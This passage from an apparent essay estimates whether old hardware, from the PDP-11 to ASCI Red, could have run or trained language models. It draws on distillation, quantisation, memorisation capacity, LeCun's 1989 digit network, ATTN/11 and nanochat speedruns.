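Evidence from much newer computers does support his claim. *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* reports that a 2011 Dell laptop with 8 GB of memory ran Llama 2 7B, quantised to about four bits per parameter, at 1.9 tokens a second. Meta also released a version of that model for conversation, which would run at the same speed, so a 200-token reply would take under two minutes. The test also used better software than llama2.c. This suggests that by 2025 people could have been talking to their computers,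 slowly, for about 14 years if the model's parameters had been available.

Defenders of the longer period can reply that Llama 3.2 1B is only one model, and that developers keep finding ways to get more ability into fewer parameters, so the best program for an old PC may improve every year. TinyStories supports this reply. Eldan and Li's networks of a few million parameters wrote better children's stories than a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, so a better choice of training text made up for a size difference of several hundred times. Hackaday similarly noted that a tiny model can be useful if its job is narrow enough.

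To keep up with speech, a model has to generate a little over three tokens a second. The Pentium II could reach that speed with about 5 million parameters using the existing llama2.c code, or about 50 million using code that ran at the chip's peak speed. For a typed conversation at one token a second, the limits rise to about 15 million and 175 million. Even with the faster code, Llama 3.2 1B would have to shrink by a factor of at least six for typing and 20 for speech.

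EXO Labs puts its hopes in BitNet, a design in which every parameter is −1, 0 or 1. The processor can subtract, skip or add instead of multiplying in most of the network, and each parameter needs only about 1.58 bits. A billion parameters would take up about 200 MB, compared with 4 GB at 32 bits each. That is still too much for the Pentium II's 128 MB, which could hold perhaps 650 million parameters if nothing else were in memory. Developers must train a model in this form to get the saving, and training still takes modern hardware.

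SupraLabs, a small developer, reported that in 2026 a user ran its 50-million-parameter model, Supra-50M Instruct, on a 1 GHz AMD Athlon PC about 26 years old. The model, which is trained to respond to requests, produced about 1.3 tokens a second, so 200 tokens would take about two and a half minutes. Its 200 MB file is too large for the memory of EXO Labs' PC, but quantising it to one byte per parameter would reduce it to about 50 MB.

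The user typed "Open the pod bay doors, HAL", a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model repeated the command with "gate" in place of "pod bay", then produced unrelated text about network machines, somebody's son and a Board that was sending a sample message. SupraLabs called the output coherent in one paragraph and "silly and drifty" in another, and the second description is fairer. The exchange was not yet a conversation, though one reply to one prompt is little evidence of how good the best possible model with 50 million parameters would be.

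## How much ability fits in a small distilled model

Llama 3.2 1B would have to shrink by a factor of at least six to hold a typed conversation on a 1998 home PC. Developers shrink models mainly through distillation, which produces a model with fewer parameters, and quantisation, which stores each parameter in less memory.

### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a network learns only from the one token that came next in the text. Distillation adds a larger, already trained model called the teacher, which processes the same text and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "She poured the tea into the", it might give 60% to "cup", 15% to "mug" and almost nothing to "piano". The small model, called the student, makes its own prediction, and the software adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

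If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the errors to reduce are:

- in ordinary training, −log q for the token that came next;
- in distillation, −Σ p log q, added up over the whole vocabulary.

The distillation error is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If a training sentence ends in "cup", an ordinary network is trained to predict only "cup" there, but the teacher's probabilities show that "mug" would also have been reasonable. The student therefore gets more information from each token.

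Distillation takes more compute per token than ordinary training. Training the student takes six operations per student parameter, and running the teacher adds two per teacher parameter. With a student of 1 billion parameters and a teacher of 8 billion, each token takes 6 billion operations for the student and 16 billion for the teacher.

A teacher model can also generate the student's training text, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did for TinyStories. Some developers first prune a large network (cut parts out of it) and use what remains as the student's starting point.

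### How quantisation works

Suppose the largest parameter in a group of 32 is 0.35. The software divides every parameter in the group by 0.05 and rounds the result to a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits in 4 bits. It stores these whole numbers along with the scale, 0.05. A parameter of 0.12 becomes 2, which the computer reads back as 0.10. Rounding introduces small errors in the parameters, and the developer hopes their combined effect does little harm.

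*LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's own description of the model, reports the effect of storing its parameters at lower precision. Meta reduced most of the parameters to 4 bits in groups of 32 but kept the vocabulary tables at 8 bits, which shrank the file from 2,358 MB to about 1,100 MB. With simple rounding, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell from 49.3% to 43.3%. When Meta trained the model further with the rounding in place, the score recovered to 49.0%.

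Ternary weights, the −1, 0 and 1 used in BitNet, take this much further. Each weight has three possible values, so it needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), from the start-up PrismML, gives a figure of 1.71 bits per parameter, which matches 1.58 bits plus a 16-bit scale for every 128 parameters. Unlike a BitNet model, Bonsai is a compressed version of an existing model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which PrismML reduced from 54 GB to 5.9 GB.

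In PrismML's own tests, the ternary version keeps 95% of the original's performance, and a version with only two values per parameter keeps 90%. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports these results and adds that the downloadable files are larger, at 7.2 GB or more. A model of 27 billion parameters may also tolerate reduced precision better than the tiny models that an old computer could hold.

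The table shows how many parameters would fit if they filled the whole memory, with no room for a program or intermediate results.

| Machine | Memory | Parameters at 4 bits | Parameters at 1.71 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-11/34 | 248 KB | 0.5 million | 1.2 million |
| PDP-10 | 1.2 MB | 2.4 million | 5.5 million |
| Cray-1 | 8 MB | 16 million | 37 million |
| 486 PC | 16 MB | 32 million | 75 million |
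| Pentium II PC | 128 MB | 256 million | 600 million |

The PDP-10 happens to suit 4-bit parameters well, since nine of them fit exactly into each of its 36-bit words.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers can measure how many facts a network holds by training it on facts whose information content they know exactly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, nearly all chosen at random. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so each one contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, of information. The facts about one person total about 47 bits, not counting the name.

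Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into short English biographies and trained networks of many sizes on them from scratch. They used the accuracy of each network's predictions to calculate the least information it could have stored. This was consistently about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, networks shown each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without that text.

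Storing the parameters in 8 bits lost nothing, but 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. This matters on a machine with little memory. At 4 bits, the Pentium II's 256 million parameters would hold about 180 million bits of knowledge. At 8 bits only 128 million parameters would fit, but they would hold 256 million bits. The smaller network would know more. (Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one method of quantisation, applied after training, and Meta's results suggest that further training can recover much of the loss.)

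Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The 8-bit network on the Pentium II would hold about 2% of that. On a PDP-10, 1.2 million parameters would hold about 2.4 million bits, enough for about 40,000 of the invented biographies at 60 bits each, including the name. An ordinary table that filled the whole memory with tightly packed facts of the same kind would hold about four times as many biographies. McCarthy's preference for explicit storage therefore seems to use memory efficiently for bare facts, although the table could not write sentences about them.

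A later experiment found a higher capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of random tokens. Such strings have no patterns, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured how many bits the trained network's predictions saved when compressing the data, and kept adding strings until the total saving levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

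These figures depend on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storage also doesn't measure every kind of ability. The rule for adding two numbers takes few bits, yet a network that has learned it can answer questions it has never seen. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised examples until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns. A small network therefore has a fairly firm limit on its knowledge but a much less certain one on its skill.

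### The best small models of 2026

Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation* compares models using the same procedure. It adjusts the scores so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0. In the grammar test, the model has to pick which of two sentences is correct. The other tests in this selection are multiple-choice questions on school science and everyday knowledge.

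| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Easier science | Harder science | Everyday knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 64.3 | 43.0 | 4.0 | 28.2 | 38.9 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 135 million | 62.7 | 44.9 | 6.3 | 19.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.5 | 19.3 | −3.4 | 12.3 | 27.9 |
| SLM 10M | 10 million | 54.4 | 14.3 | −1.9 | 7.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-S 1.4M | 1.4 million | 32.0 | 9.0 | −4.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

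GPT-2, from 2019, still has the best grammar score in the table. Newer models of about the same size have improved mostly in what they know. Only GPT-S 1.4M would fit on a PDP-10 at 4 bits per parameter. On the grammar test it picks the correct sentence about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and on the questions it does little better than chance.

A language model small enough to fit in a 486 with 16 MB of memory can write simple stories. According to TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?*, a developer in 2026 ran a 28.9-million-parameter model on a $10 microcontroller, where it produced text like that of TinyStories at almost ten tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would take up about 14.5 MB.

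The best candidate for the Pentium II is probably the 230-million-parameter model described in Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* (June 2026), which the comparison leaves out. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 115 MB, and at the processor's peak speed it would produce a token every 1.3 seconds. It scored 71.7% on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a limit on its length. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B scored slightly higher, at 73.2%, according to kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*, but its 4-bit file is 173 MB, too large for the PC's memory.

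Following instructions needs much less capacity than answering difficult questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, LFM2.5-230M scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, scored 96.0%, according to Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's results. According to a forum reply on Hugging Face, the small model scored 29% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Its developer, Liquid AI, recommends it for tasks such as extracting data from documents and advises against using it for advanced mathematics, programming or creative writing.

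The model is small, but training it took a lot of compute. Liquid AI trained it on 19 trillion tokens, more than 80,000 per parameter. The 6ND estimate gives 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red about 780 years.

### Will the models keep shrinking?

If developers keep fitting the same ability into fewer parameters, today's small models are weak evidence of what an old PC could eventually run. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group from Tsinghua University, tries to measure how fast this happens. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters that a reference series of models would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model has. A model with 1 billion parameters that performs like a reference model of 3 billion has a density of 3. According to the summary of the result in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the best density doubled about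 every 3.3 months across 29 openly available models released at different dates.

At that rate, the size needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 12 a year. Starting from Llama 3.2 1B in September 2024, a model of 8 million parameters should have matched it by September 2026, and an equally capable model could fit on a PDP-10 by early 2027. By the start of 2033 such a model would need only one parameter, which is impossible, so the trend must break down before then.

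There are signs that it already has for models this small. LFM2.5-230M appeared 21 months after Llama 3.2 1B. It follows instructions better than the conversational version of Llama, which scored 59.5% on IFEval, but it is worse at arithmetic problems, on which Meta reports a score of 44.4% for Llama. If the two models are roughly equal overall, the necessary size fell by a factor of about five in that time, whereas the law predicts a factor of about 80. This is only one pair of models, and their developers may have tested them differently, but the gap is large. The 10-million-parameter model in the table above is also far less capable than Llama 3.2 1B.

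The Tsinghua group acknowledged that its measure is relative, because nobody can yet measure a language model's absolute ability accurately. The measure relied on standard tests, and developers can raise a model's scores by choosing training text that resembles the tests. The group nevertheless expected the law to hold for "a considerable period".

A more basic objection is that skills may compress much better than facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared about 100 open models and found no increase over time in the factual knowledge stored per parameter, as expected from the storage experiments. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.2 1B could hold up to 2.5 billion bits of knowledge, while a full PDP-10 memory holds only 9.4 million bits in total. A model on a PDP-10 could match Llama 3.2 1B only on tasks that need very little of that knowledge.

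### A small network for puzzles

Some developers accept this limit and train small models for one job. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released several 90-million-parameter models in 2026, each for a particular domain. A much smaller network has done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

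*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored most large language models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

The network gets more out of its few parameters by using them repeatedly. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, it starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It therefore needs little memory but a lot of arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, it would fit in the 16 MB of a well-equipped 486. For a 30 by 30 grid, even with only one update of the notes per round, 16 rounds would take about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, or 19 minutes on a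 Pentium II at peak speed.

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model was trained from scratch on the competition's own puzzles, without any earlier training on text. It had no teacher model, so a small model can sometimes learn a narrow skill without help from a large one. But the network learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it needs further training before it can attempt a new one. It cannot read a question in English, and it can only do the kinds of puzzle it has trained on.

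### The full bill for Llama 3.2 1B

Llama 3.2 1B is a general model, and Meta's description of it is detailed enough to estimate most of the compute used to produce it. Meta pruned a larger model, which Novita AI, a company that hosts AI models, identifies as Llama 3.1 8B. It then trained the remaining 1.23 billion parameters on up to 9 trillion tokens. For part of this training, the targets were the predictions of two teacher models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

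The student's own training comes to 6 × 1.23 billion × 9 trillion = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take ASCI Red about 2,000 years at its Linpack speed. The true figure may be several times higher, because Meta reports 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and at 6.6 × 10²² operations those chips would have averaged only about a twentieth of their peak speed.

Meta used another 86,000 chip-hours to compute the teachers' predictions, which it also used to train a 3-billion-parameter student. The H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so this took at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the 70-billion-parameter teacher on all 9 trillion tokens would have taken four times as much, so that teacher must have processed only part of the text.

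Training the teachers takes the most compute. Morris and colleagues report that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the estimate below assumes the same amount for the larger one.

| Step | FLOP | Time on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.2 1B | 6.6 × 10²² | 2,000 years |
| Generating the teachers' predictions | at most 3 × 10²³ | at most 9,000 years |
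| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 21,000 years |
| Training Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 187,000 years |

Training the two teachers took about 100 times as much arithmetic as training the student. The 70-billion-parameter model would not have fitted in ASCI Red's memory during training. Each parameter requires storing four numbers (the parameter itself, its correction and two others), which at four bytes per number comes to about 1.1 terabytes.

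Meta built the teachers for other purposes and could use them for any number of students, so the extra compute for Llama 3.2 1B in 2024 was only the amount in the first two rows. But a laboratory in 1997 had no existing teacher to use, so it would have had to train at least one before it could distil anything.

Distillation thus moves most of the training compute to the teacher, but the student still has to be trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the source of the fuller operation count used earlier, found that ordinary training is generally the better use of compute when a developer would have to train a teacher for only one student. Ordinary training of a model like Llama 3.2 1B would still have taken ASCI Red about 2,000 years, and perhaps longer to reach the same ability without a teacher.

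## Neural networks trained on the old machines themselves

Researchers trained neural networks on ordinary workstations in the 1980s. These networks had a few thousand parameters, and each did one narrow task.

### The postal digit network of 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), by Yann LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a network that reads the digits of American postal codes. The network takes a 16-by-16-pixel greyscale image of one digit and produces ten numbers, one for each digit it might be. It learned by backpropagation, the method described earlier, which works backwards from the error.

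A short diagonal stroke looks much the same wherever it falls in an image. The first layer of the network therefore had 12 small detectors, each covering 5 by 5 pixels, and applied each one at 64 positions with the same 25 parameters. Because of this sharing, the network had only 9,760 parameters for its 64,660 connections, so it needed fewer examples to learn from.

Sharing changes the sums, because a shared parameter takes part in many multiplications. The estimate of two operations per parameter would be far too low here, so the count has to use connections:

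- reading one digit takes 2 × 64,660, or about 129,000 operations;
- training takes 6 × 64,660 operations per example, and the network saw 167,693 examples, which makes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations.

The examples came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors had already found the ZIP codes and cut them into single digits. LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 digits, going through them 23 times, and kept 2,007 for testing. The network misclassified 102 of the test digits, or 5.0%. Rejecting the 12.1% of digits whose classifications were least certain reduced the error on the rest to 1%. Many of the mistakes came from bad cutting, which had left a digit broken or joined to part of its neighbour.

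Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which works out to about 250,000 operations a second. The true speed was somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out the testing after every pass and some extra arithmetic that the training method needed.

LeCun and colleagues then moved the finished network, which had taken three days to train on a workstation, to a signal-processing chip on a board inside a personal computer. The chip classified more than 30 digits a second, or 10 to 12 including the time to capture and scale each image. The rescue argument relies on training a network on one machine and running it on another, which was already practical in 1989.

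Three days is nearly 8 million times as long as a thirtieth of a second. Training accounts for a factor of about 500,000, because it takes three times as much arithmetic per example and used 167,693 examples. The remaining factor of about 15 is how much faster the chip did this kind of arithmetic than the Sun. At the speed it reached when reading digits, the chip could have done the training arithmetic in under five hours if somebody had written a training program for it.

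The three days also cover only one training run. LeCun and colleagues tried networks with fewer detectors, which did worse, and networks without shared parameters. One network without shared parameters, with 10,690 connections, misread 8.1% of the test digits. The successful network had about as many parameters but needed six times as much arithmetic, so trying the better design took more computing time.

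A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), describes a later network with 2,578 parameters and 98,442 connections. The group made it by removing parameters from an earlier network that had four times as many. Its error rate was 3.4% on a test that now included 700 printed digits, all of which it read correctly. On handwriting alone the rate was about 4.6%, a slight improvement after another three-day run on a newer Sun.

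Three days was quick for the time. LeCun and colleagues put the word "only" in quotation marks when they compared that time with the 18 days Alex Waibel had taken to train a speech network on a small supercomputer. Waibel found this so slow that he proposed building large networks from smaller ones trained separately. Thirty years later, LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

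### The same network in 2022

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the llama2.c program, repeated the postal experiment in March 2022. His MacBook Air trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation. An A100 chip was slower than the MacBook because the network was too small to use the chip's full capacity. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets* (2023) has since turned Karpathy's work into a course exercise.

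The original images appear to be lost. Karpathy substituted digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves out. His copy of the network misclassified 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

He then asked how much a researcher who knew the methods of 2022 could have improved the network in 1989 without collecting more data or slowing down the finished network. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

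| Change | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 1989 design) | 23 | 82 |
| Train the outputs as probabilities | 23 | 87 |
| Adjust the step size separately for each parameter | 23 | 72 |
| Shift the training images by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Switch off random units during training, and use a simpler unit | 80 | 32 |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60%. None of them would have been hard to program on the Sun, so missing knowledge was part of what limited the network in 1989, as McCarthy would have expected.

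But the better training took longer. Eighty passes would have taken more than ten days on the Sun. All five runs in the table come to 209 passes, or 27 days, not counting the ideas that Karpathy tried and dropped. His laptop needed only minutes for a run, so he could try many ideas that didn't work. He also started with a list of methods that other people had already tested on much larger networks.

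More data helped too. With 50,000 training digits and 100 passes, the 1989 design made 54 errors, or 24 with the modern methods added. Karpathy pointed out that the extra data would not have slowed the finished network, though somebody would have had to pay for labelling the images. Training would have taken about three months on the Sun, because 100 passes through 50,000 digits is 5 million examples, 30 times the original number.

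After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He expected that further large gains would require a bigger network, and wrote that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck "without a bigger computer".

### A transformer on a PDP-11

The postal network used methods from its own decade, but in March 2026 a programmer who publishes as dbrll trained a transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a version of the small 1970s computer described earlier. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its main feature is attention, the step that relates each token to the others.

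dbrll's *ATTN/11* has 1,216 parameters in a single layer and learns to reverse a row of eight digits. Given 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5, it should answer 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. An ordinary program can do this in a few instructions. The network has to discover from examples that the first digit of the answer is always the last digit of the input, whatever that digit happens to be, and likewise for the other seven places. The values of the digits give it no help in finding the right positions, so the task is a fair test of attention.

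The program uses fixed-point arithmetic instead of floating-point hardware, storing fractions as whole numbers with an agreed scale. If the unit is 1/256, then 384 represents 1.5. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result in units of 1/65,536, and shifting it eight binary places to the right restores the original scale.

Units of 1/256 are fine enough for running the network but too coarse for training it. A correction of 0.0001 would round to zero, and the network would stop learning. dbrll therefore used units of 1/32,768 for the corrections and kept a 32-bit master copy of each parameter, in which very small changes can add up. The exponentials needed to turn the network's outputs into probabilities come from a precomputed table of 256 values.

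The program had to fit in 32 KB of memory. The parameters and their corrections take up 9.6 KB:

- 4.8 KB for the master copies;
- 2.4 KB for the rounded copies that run the network;
- 2.4 KB for the corrections.

The finished network needs only the rounded copies, which take a quarter of that space. The whole program, including code, tables and intermediate results, uses 19.2 KB. dbrll decided against Adam, a popular modern training method, because it stores two more numbers for each parameter and would have raised the memory requirement to 64 KB.

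After 350 training steps, the network was getting every digit right. It then reversed ten test rows without a mistake. Training took 5.5 minutes.

The training compute depends on how many rows of digits the program uses in each step. Its memory has room for one row and its answer at a time. The progress reports, which appear every 50 steps, also give accuracies that are all multiples of 1/400 once one allows for rounding, and 50 rows of eight digits make 400. So each step almost certainly uses one row. The standard estimate is then

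6 × 1,216 parameters × 8 digits × 350 steps ≈ 20 million operations.

A layer-by-layer count gives nearly the same total. The formula omits the attention arithmetic but includes parameters that the network looks up and never multiplies, and these two errors roughly cancel. Twenty million operations in 5.5 minutes is about 62,000 a second.

Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* reports that Dave Plummer, a retired Microsoft developer, ran the program on his own PDP-11, so the result does not depend on one carefully restored machine. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* wrongly adds that a 1960s IBM computer also trained the transformer. dbrll had trained a much simpler network on that computer, an IBM 1130, to learn the logical operation "exclusive or". He thought training the transformer on it might have taken a week.

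### Where the factor of 70 came from

dbrll's first version, in the programming language Fortran, would have needed about 6.5 hours on the real machine by his estimate. The final version is about 70 times as fast on the same hardware, enough to turn an overnight job into a coffee break.

Part of the saving came from learning in fewer steps. The first version used the same step size for every parameter and needed 1,500 steps. dbrll tuned the step sizes by hand and found that the attention parameters learned best with a step size 32 times that of the output parameters, which reduced the number to 600. The final version needed 350 steps, fewer than the first by a factor of about 4.3.

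The other factor, about 16, came from faster steps. A step took 15 seconds in Fortran and less than a second in hand-written assembly language with fixed-point arithmetic. Good programmers in the 1970s knew these techniques and could have made most of the saving themselves if they had known what to program.

*MacMind*, a transformer of similar dimensions for the Macintosh SE/30, shows how much training speed depends on the programming. The SE/30 is much newer and faster than the PDP-11/34, but *MacMind* is written in HyperTalk, which the computer interprets line by line. Each training step takes several seconds, and the full training takes hours.

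### What else the PDP-11 could have trained

At 62,000 operations a second, the million-parameter network from the first worked example would take about 300 years to train. Other networks would take very different amounts of time. The figures for the story models assume 6.55 billion training tokens, as before.

| Network | Parameters | Training operations | Time at ATTN/11's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
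| ATTN/11 | 1,216 | 2 × 10⁷ | 5.5 minutes |
| Postal digits (1989) | 9,760 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 12 days |
| Smallest story model | 260,000 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 5,000 years |
| Larger story model | 15 million | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 years |

Less text would probably have been enough to train the larger story model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it would need 300 million tokens and about 14,000 years of training. The model also would not fit in the machine's memory.

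The postal network's result is the surprising one. A small computer of 1976 could have trained it to read handwritten digits in under two weeks, if 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic is accurate enough for the task. Nobody seems to have tried this on a PDP-11. The parameters and corrections would take about 80 KB in ATTN/11's format, and the training images, at almost 2 MB, could have stayed on disk. For this task, the hardware-sufficiency claim seems to hold for training as well as running the network, without relying on the rescue argument.

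dbrll has concluded more generally that hardware was never the bottleneck and ideas were. His own program is weak evidence for that. Reversing eight digits needed only 350 examples, and the story models need at least a hundred million times as much training arithmetic. No amount of careful assembly language will make up a difference of that size.

ATTN/11 also depended on a design from 2017 and on tools from the 2020s. dbrll knew before he started that a transformer could learn to reverse digits, because Google had included that task in its tests. He worked out the arithmetic on a modern computer with software that shows the range of every intermediate number and can catch a single missing shift. AI tools helped him with the algorithms, but he checked the results on the hardware himself.

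Karpathy tried a miniature transformer on the postal digits, of about the same size as the 1989 network and using about as much arithmetic, but could not get it to do as well as the older design. He also noted that several other inventions of the following 33 years matter only in much larger networks. This was one informal attempt at one task, but it suggests that a programmer in 1976 who had thought of attention could have tested it on a small computer and seen no reason to keep it.

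## Whether a 1990s supercomputer could have trained GPT-2

A PDP-11 was too slow to show what attention is good for. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, did more arithmetic in one second than dbrll's PDP-11 could in eight months. Suppose ASCI Red's owners had received complete instructions from 2026 for training a language model, including the program, the settings and advice on what text to use. This is the most favourable case for old hardware, because nobody in 1997 would have had to discover anything.

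OpenAI's GPT-2 is a suitable target. The full-size version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent English. The smallest version has 124 million parameters, and is usually the one people mean when they say they have trained GPT-2 in a few minutes.

### The original training run

Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that OpenAI trained the full-size model for 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 chips, which are Google's AI processors, at a cost of about $43,000. OpenAI did not publish the number of operations, but it can be estimated:

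FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A TPU v3 chip peaks at 123 trillion FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation the total is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The true figure may be four times as high, at 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Karpathy calculated the cost at $8 an hour for each TPU, which is what Google charged for a board of four chips, so his 32 "chips" were probably boards.

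ASCI Red was still growing during 1997. TOP500's *ASCI Red* gives its Linpack speed in November as 1,338 billion FLOP/s, a quarter faster than in June. At that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken 17 years on the lower estimate and 68 years on the higher one.

### The cheapest recipes of 2026

Karpathy's nanochat is a short, open program for training a chatbot from scratch. Its contributors compete to match the full-size GPT-2 as quickly as possible on one computer with eight H100 chips. The new model has to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 standard tests. In January 2026 Karpathy managed this in 3.04 hours for about $73. Mintlify's documentation for nanochat puts the training compute at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and compares the resulting model to a "kindergartener". On ASCI Red the training would have taken

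4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (1.338 × 10¹²) ≈ 30 million seconds, or 346 days.

The chip time supports this figure. Eight H100s running at their peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s would perform 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 3.04 hours, so the documented total implies a utilisation of 46%. That is high but plausible for a program written for a speed competition. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the two Chinese companies they studied, whose chips have slower memory and connections.

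Apidog, a software company, reports a later nanochat record of 1.65 hours. If utilisation was 40%, that run used 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take ASCI Red 163 days. The total could be up to twice as high, because nanochat now does some of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at double speed.

A separate contest, modded-nanogpt, uses the smallest GPT-2 as its starting point. The goal is an average error of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, at which the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Karpathy's 2024 program took 45 minutes on eight H100s, and later entrants cut this to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Wang (2026) reports a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026.

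| Target | Recipe | Training FLOP | Time on ASCI Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 7 × 10²⁰ to 2.9 × 10²¹ | 17 to 68 years |
| Full-size GPT-2 | nanochat, January 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 346 days |
| Full-size GPT-2 | nanochat, 1.65-hour record | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 163 days |
| Smallest GPT-2 | Karpathy, 2024 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 64 days |
| Smallest GPT-2 | modded-nanogpt, June 2026 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 days |

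The figure for Karpathy's 2024 program comes from the formula 6ND, where N is 124 million parameters and D is 10 billion tokens. The figure for the June 2026 record again assumes 40% utilisation.

These times are far shorter than the 2,000 years ASCI Red would have needed for just the final training stage of Llama 3.2 1B, mainly because the recipes use billions of tokens instead of trillions.

The smallest GPT-2 would also have been useful outside the laboratory. At 4 bits per parameter, its 62 MB would fit in the memory of a 1998 home PC, and a Pentium II running at peak speed would produce more than one token a second. With a modern training recipe, a national laboratory could therefore have trained a model in about two months that people could run at home. This supports the rescue argument, since even the training was feasible.

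### What the division leaves out

Dividing FLOP by Linpack speed assumes that the machine could train a network as efficiently as it solved equations. Mattson and Henry's *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* describes 4,536 computing nodes with two Pentium Pro processors each. Each node had 128 MB of memory, and the whole machine had 594 GB.

Training the full-size GPT-2 requires storing four numbers per parameter, or 24 GB at four bytes each. That is only 4% of the machine's total memory, but no single node could hold it, so the programmers would have had to spread each copy of the network over about 190 nodes, plus more for intermediate results. The machine could have held 16 copies, with about 280 nodes for each. Each copy would have processed different text, and the copies would have combined their corrections after every batch.

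Communication between processors turns out to be a small problem. With a batch of half a million tokens, the arithmetic for one step is

6 × 1.5 billion × 500,000 = 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP,

which takes ASCI Red 56 minutes. The corrections for one copy take up 6 GB, so those for all 16 copies take up 96 GB. The connections across the middle of the machine could carry 51.6 GB a second. Even if every correction had to cross it, the transfer would take about two seconds. The nodes within a copy must also exchange intermediate results, but there would be plenty of time for that too. The processors were so slow that the network could easily keep up with them.

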